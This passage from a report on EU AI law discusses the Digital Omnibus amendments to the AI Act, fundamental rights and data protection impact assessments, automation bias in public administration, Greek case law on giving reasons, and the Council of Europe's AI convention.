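Papakonstantinou is more doubtful that rules can bring sovereignty. He observes that Europe mostly regulates technology that other countries develop, and he sees it as a user of that technology, though a powerful one. He supposes that an American ban would change an AI product's code everywhere, while a European ban might only produce a worse version for Europe. Mitrou's definition of sovereignty also requires more than regulatory power, since an EU that depends on foreign models has limited freedom to act.

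### The Digital Omnibus

Pressure to loosen the rules grew after Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, linked regulation to Europe's weak competitiveness in a 2024 report. On 19 November 2025 the Commission published the Digital Omnibus as two proposed regulations, one of them amending the AI Act. The Greek digital rights organisation Homo Digitalis criticised the proposals in *Προτεινόμενοι Κανονισμοί Digital Omnibus* (2025) ("Proposed Digital Omnibus Regulations"), whose full title describes them as a dismantling of digital rights under the name of "technical reforms".

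The most important change concerned timing. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the technical standards that would help companies comply were not ready. The Commission therefore proposed to make the start date depend on when standards and other support became available. The standards turn general requirements, such as human oversight, into specifications that engineers can follow. Companies do not have to use them, but those that do can be presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act.

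Mitrou asks in the title of her section on the Omnibus whether it is simplification or deregulation, and she does not choose outright. She finds efforts to strengthen the economy understandable given international competition, and writes that the delay seems to correct the legislators' early optimism about how soon everyone would be ready. She also attributes the proposals partly to pressure from political and business interests, mainly outside the EU.

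Her strongest criticism is that the Commission lacked evidence for such extensive changes. It did not carry out full impact assessments, arguing that reform was urgent and the assessments would take too long. Mitrou objects that the reforms therefore stigmatise existing duties as disproportionate obstacles without adequate proof. This is especially serious for a risk-based law, because legislators who justify duties by the harm they prevent should examine that harm before removing or postponing those duties.

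Mitrou also criticises the Commission's proposal on AI literacy. Since February 2025, Article 4 of the Act has required providers and deployers to do what they can to ensure that their staff know enough about AI. An employer might have to teach recruiters how its ranking software works and what mistakes it can make. Under the proposal, the Commission and member states would instead have to "encourage" companies to do this.

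Mitrou concedes that the original literacy duty was rather vague and had no explicit penalty, but she considers it an essential part of accountability and finds the proposal striking. She cites a January 2026 joint opinion in which the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor argued that encouragement should supplement the companies' duty, not replace it. In their executive summary, Μήτρου and colleagues express surprise that the Commission now seems to regard literacy as a "burden".

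The Council gave its final approval to the AI amendments on 29 June 2026, one day before the study's cut-off date. They took effect on 27 July, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The final law fixes the start of the high-risk duties at 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. This gives the provider of the program that ranks job applicants 16 more months to comply than the original Act did.

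The amendment also banned "nudification" apps, which create sexual or naked images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. It took effect in December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The original list of prohibited practices did not include these uses, as one would expect from Panagopoulou's objection. Parliament had backed the ban only in March, so legislators corrected the omission fairly quickly, but they had to amend the Act to do it.

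## Do impact assessments and supervision protect privacy and equal treatment?

Mitrou thinks that many AI systems carry an inherent danger of discrimination, because machine-learning algorithms are meant to categorise, rank and separate. She makes this argument in Μήτρου and colleagues, where she wrote the chapters on fundamental rights and on public administration. She had already written in 2019 that profiling and classification algorithms determine how organisations assess and manage people.

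Distinguishing between people is not unlawful in itself. A bank, for example, may treat an applicant with large debts differently from one with none. But Article 21 of the EU Charter prohibits discrimination on grounds such as sex, ethnic origin, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. Discrimination can also be indirect, when an apparently neutral criterion puts a protected group at a disadvantage without good reason.

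### How bias enters a system

According to Mitrou, bias can enter an AI system at several stages. Developers decide which characteristics the system considers and how to measure its success, and these choices may reflect their preconceptions. The training data may include too few people from some groups or record past decisions that were unfair. She mentions employment and predictive policing as areas where this happens. For example, if the police used to search one neighbourhood more than others, they will have recorded more offences there, and a system trained on those records may send them back there.

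Users can also misread the results. If a system links people's place of residence with their ethnic origin or social position, users may see a causal relationship that probably does not exist. Mitrou adds that a group's behaviour is not a safe basis for predicting what one member will do, yet individuals suffer when an authority acts on such a prediction.

Automation may also reduce discrimination. Mitrou notes that the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), which advises EU institutions and member states, accepted in 2020 that algorithms can sometimes limit prejudice by reducing reliance on human judgement. She agrees that AI could curb bias and corruption in public offices, but thinks it is a mistake to consider a system objective merely because it relies on data. Applying the same criteria to everyone removes the whims of individual officials, but any bias in those criteria affects every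 case, not just those handled by one prejudiced official.

### Profiling and human dignity

Better data would not remove every objection to profiling. Mitrou argues that an authority that sorts people into behavioural types risks treating each of them as an example of a type rather than as an autonomous person. She thinks this raises a question under the Greek constitution, which requires respect for human worth. This risk also helps explain her concern about social scoring and crime prediction, two practices the AI Act bans. She cites the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, which warned in a 2026 handbook that AI can dehumanise people by reducing them to data points.

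Mitrou's main example of harmful profiling is SyRI, a Dutch system that used people's social and economic characteristics to look for benefit fraud. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that SyRI violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found that the legislation behind the system was too opaque and too hard to verify to justify the intrusion. Mitrou regards the judgment as a landmark in applying human rights law to AI in welfare.

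### The two impact assessments

The GDPR and the AI Act both require some organisations to look for such harms in advance. Under Article 35 of the GDPR, a controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) if its processing is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk, typically through extensive profiling that leads to decisions with legal effects. The controller describes the processing, assesses whether it is necessary and proportionate, identifies the risks and sets out measures to reduce them. If the risk would remain high, the controller must consult the data protection authority before going ahead.

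Article 27 of the AI Act adds the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). Public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, must carry out a FRIA if they deploy a high-risk system listed in Annex III, unless the system is for critical infrastructure. Any deployer that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance, must also carry one out.

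Most other private companies have no such duty. A private employer that uses AI to rank job applicants does not need a FRIA, even though the system is high-risk. It would normally still need a DPIA.

A FRIA must cover:

- the process in which the deployer will use the system
- how long and how often the deployer will use it
- the categories of people and groups it is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to them
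- the arrangements for human oversight
- what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaints

The deployer must complete the assessment before first using the system, though in similar cases it may rely on an earlier FRIA or on an assessment by the provider. It must update the information if any of these elements changes. It must notify the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks whether AI systems comply with the Act, using a template from the Commission's AI Office. Public authorities must also register their use of the system in an EU database, with summaries of both assessments.

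If a DPIA already covers some of the required points, the FRIA complements it, so the deployer need not repeat that work. But the FRIA has no equivalent to the GDPR's prior consultation. The deployer reports the FRIA's results without having to wait for approval, and Article 27 does not say when a risk is serious enough to abandon the system. The duty to carry out a FRIA is part of the high-risk rules that the Digital Omnibus postponed, so it will not apply until December 2027.

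### An illustration: flagging welfare fraud

Suppose a public authority wants to use an AI system similar to SyRI to flag people who may be claiming a benefit fraudulently, and to stop payments once officials confirm the fraud. The high-risk systems listed in Annex III include those that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits. Mitrou considers this classification justified because claimants usually depend on the payments and are vulnerable in relation to the authority.

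The two assessments might ask the following questions:

| Subject | DPIA | FRIA |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Does the law allow the authority to combine tax, housing and benefit records? Could it find fraud with less data? | At what point in an investigation will officials see the flag, and how often will the system run? |
| People | Whose data will the authority process, including other members of the household? | Which groups might the system wrongly flag more often, such as migrants or single parents? |
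| Harm | Are the records accurate, and what could they reveal about someone's health or relationships? | Could a family lose its income, or could people stop claiming benefits they need? |
| Safeguards | Who can see the data, and when will the authority delete them? | Can officials reject a flag, and how can a claimant complain and have payments restored? |

In practice the questions overlap, since a DPIA must also consider discrimination and other rights.

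An invented example shows why the questions about groups matter. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 recipients are committing fraud. The system correctly flags 900 of them, but also flags 4,950 (5%) of the 99,000 honest recipients. About 85% of the 5,850 people it flags have therefore done nothing wrong.

The average error rate can also hide unequal treatment. If the system wrongly flags 14% of the 9,900 honest recipients in a poor district and 4% of the 89,100 elsewhere, it still wrongly flags 4,950 people in total. The authority would discover this difference only if it measured errors separately for each group. Article 27 requires the authority to identify specific risks to groups but does not require it to measure errors this way.

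### What Mitrou expects of the FRIA

Mitrou writes that public authorities can use automated decision systems legitimately only if they assess and weigh the systems' effects. In her view, the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) extends the risk-based approach to a wider set of rights, including dignity, non-discrimination and freedom of expression. The GDPR already requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) to consider people's rights and freedoms in general, so the extension is smaller than it may seem. The FRIA is more distinctive in requiring deployers to name the groups at risk and plan what to do if something goes wrong.

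Mitrou also expects the FRIA to cover effects on society, including what citizens expect from public services. She draws on a 2025 article by Anna Thomaidou and Konstantinos Limniotis about how the FRIA interacts with the GDPR. They stress that AI can influence collective decision-making, social trust and public governance as well as individual outcomes. In their executive summary, Mitrou and colleagues likewise call for an assessment of effects on society and democracy.

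Article 27 is narrower than this. It covers harm to the people and groups the system is likely to affect and does not mention democracy or social trust. The welfare authority could comply without asking whether its system would make citizens less willing to deal with the state. Combining the FRIA with the DPIA would save work, but an authority that just added a few questions to its usual data protection form could easily miss these wider effects.

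Choosing a method for a FRIA is also difficult. Mitrou says the assessment needs legal, ethical and technical expertise. Citing Gianclaudio Malgieri and Cristiana Santos, she writes that estimates of the likelihood of harm should consider technical factors, such as a model's accuracy, and social ones, such as the vulnerability of the people affected. She says that applying the Act effectively requires, among other things, developing methods to assess the quality and representativeness of the data, the design of the algorithm, and its ethical and social consequences. A template helps deployers remember the questions, but without a shared method two authorities could assess the same system and reach different conclusions.

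### Human oversight that exists only on paper

Mitrou asks how far people can really distance themselves from an AI system's recommendation, even when the system only supports their decision. She accepts that leaving the decision to a human limits the system's influence in principle, and some people argue that it removes most of these concerns. The FRA, which published a report on assessing high-risk AI in December 2025, wants a clear and narrow reading of the AI Act's exemption for procedural and preparatory tasks. It argues that a tool that looks merely supportive can have a decisive influence in practice.

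The main reason for doubt is automation bias, the tendency of people to follow a machine's recommendation without checking it. Mitrou cites research by Guillermo Lazcoz and Paul de Hert on why people fail to intervene. Some assume the system knows better, while others are tired or have too many cases. In the welfare example, officials with 5,850 flags to review might do little more than confirm them. Mitrou gives no figures for how often officials accept bad recommendations, so the size of the problem in Greek administration remains unclear.

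Officials may also find it easier to agree with an AI system if they have to justify only their disagreements. Mitrou cites Article 11 of Greek Law 5142/2024, which addresses this by letting officials at the Hellenic Cadastre, the national land registry, depart from an AI system's recommendation without giving reasons. This removes one incentive to follow the system, though it does not give officials more time or help them understand its mistakes.

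Under Article 14 of the AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to interpret its output correctly, and to disregard or reverse it. They must also be aware of automation bias. Mitrou warns that oversight may still become a "pretence of control" (translated) unless overseers have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. She recommends special training for public officials, including in how to evaluate a system's results critically. An authority would also have to give them enough time to do this.

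### Opacity and the duty to give reasons

Even a careful official may be unable to check an opaque system's recommendation. This is a particular problem in public administration, where authorities generally have to give reasons for their decisions. Mitrou writes that the difficulty is greatest when a decision rests on a statistical evaluation and neither the criteria nor their weight is clear. If AI only prepares the decision, the official can give proper reasons only if they can follow the process, at least afterwards.

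The Greek administration had essentially argued that it made no sense to require reasons for individual decisions based on automated data processing, because nobody could dispute the scientific reliability of the process. Greece's highest administrative court, the Council of State, rejected this argument in decision 1206/2024. It confirmed that the duty to give reasons is part of the rule of law and is connected with transparency, legality and effective judicial protection.

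This suggests the welfare authority could not justify stopping a payment merely by citing a flag. It would need reasons the claimant could challenge, such as undeclared income that officials had verified. The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act could also help the claimant find out what part the system played.

Mitrou sees more scope for automation where the law sets clear, stable criteria and leaves the authority no discretion. She is more doubtful about automating decisions that require officials to weigh conflicting rights or to apply terms such as "public interest" or "serious risk", which they must often interpret case by case. She reports an argument that fully automated decisions are acceptable only if they benefit the person concerned. She considers automatic traffic fines lawful only if the driver can contest them.

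### Supervision and remedies

Although the AI Act applies directly in every member state, it leaves much of its enforcement to national law. Mitrou explains that each state must designate market surveillance authorities and bodies that protect fundamental rights, and set penalties within the Act's limits. In 2024 she warned that national authorities would apply the Act differently. A shared regulation can't fully prevent this if one country's authority has many specialists and another's has few.

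In November 2024 Greece named four bodies to protect fundamental rights under the Act: the Hellenic Data Protection Authority, the Greek Ombudsman, the Hellenic Authority for Communication Security and Privacy, and the Greek National Commission for Human Rights. Under Article 77, such bodies can demand the documents that the Act requires companies and authorities to keep. If the documents are not enough to show whether someone has violated fundamental rights, the bodies can ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical tests.

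Mitrou wants the law to define each authority's powers clearly, to avoid overlap, and to set up joint procedures for handling complaints and violations. She also insists that the authorities be independent and have enough money, staff and technical resources. These conditions matter for the fundamental rights impact assessment because the market surveillance authority receives the results, while other authorities may have the expertise in discrimination or privacy. If nobody reads the assessments critically, they could become a formality, like the oversight she criticises.

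Penalties for public bodies are also uncertain. They are the main group that must carry out a FRIA, but the Act lets each member state decide how far authorities can impose administrative fines on them. The Act sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaching deployers' general duties under Article 26, but not for failing to carry out a FRIA, so the penalty for that failure depends on national rules.

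Nathalie Smuha and Karen Yeung make a broader objection in their chapter on the AI Act in a 2025 Cambridge handbook on AI law, ethics and policy, arguing that the Act leaves critical regulatory tasks to AI providers without adequate oversight or means of redress. The rules for high-risk systems support their argument. For most uses in Annex III, providers assess their own compliance, and no outside body has to inspect the system before it goes on the market. The FRIA adds a check by the deployer, but this too is largely a self-assessment, and the deployer depends on the provider for much of the technical information.

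The objection about redress is also largely justified. Anyone who believes that someone has breached the AI Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, but the Act gives victims no right to compensation. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a proposed directive that would have made it easier to claim damages for harm from AI. The GDPR, by contrast, lets people complain to a data protection authority, challenge its decision in court, sue the controller or processor directly and claim compensation for damage. People who suffer discrimination may also have a claim under equality law, though it can be hard to find evidence if they do not know how the system treated others.

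### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe adopted its Framework Convention on AI in 2024, the same year as the AI Act. Mitrou calls the Convention a landmark. It concentrates on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not regulate product safety or the market for AI systems. Its principles include dignity, individual autonomy, equality, privacy, transparency and accountability. Mitrou highlights a requirement to avoid presenting AI as human in ways that violate human dignity.

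The convention's approach to impact assessment is broader than Article 27 of the AI Act. Mitrou recounts that negotiators particularly emphasised the subject and eventually agreed on a framework for managing risks. States must ensure that AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law are identified, assessed, prevented and mitigated. This is closer to the assessment she wants than the AI Act's list of what a fundamental rights impact assessment must contain.

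The convention is weaker in other respects. It places duties on states but gives them considerable freedom in how to fulfil them, including how to apply the principles to private companies. Mitrou expects this to produce uneven protection, and notes that the convention has no substantial enforcement mechanism. She still thinks agreement on minimum rules matters because AI crosses borders, and points out that non-European states such as the United States, Canada and Japan took part in the negotiations.

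The convention also creates no court where individuals can complain. Someone who wrongly loses a benefit because of an AI system may therefore get more help from the older European Convention on Human Rights, which the Dutch court relied on in the SyRI case.
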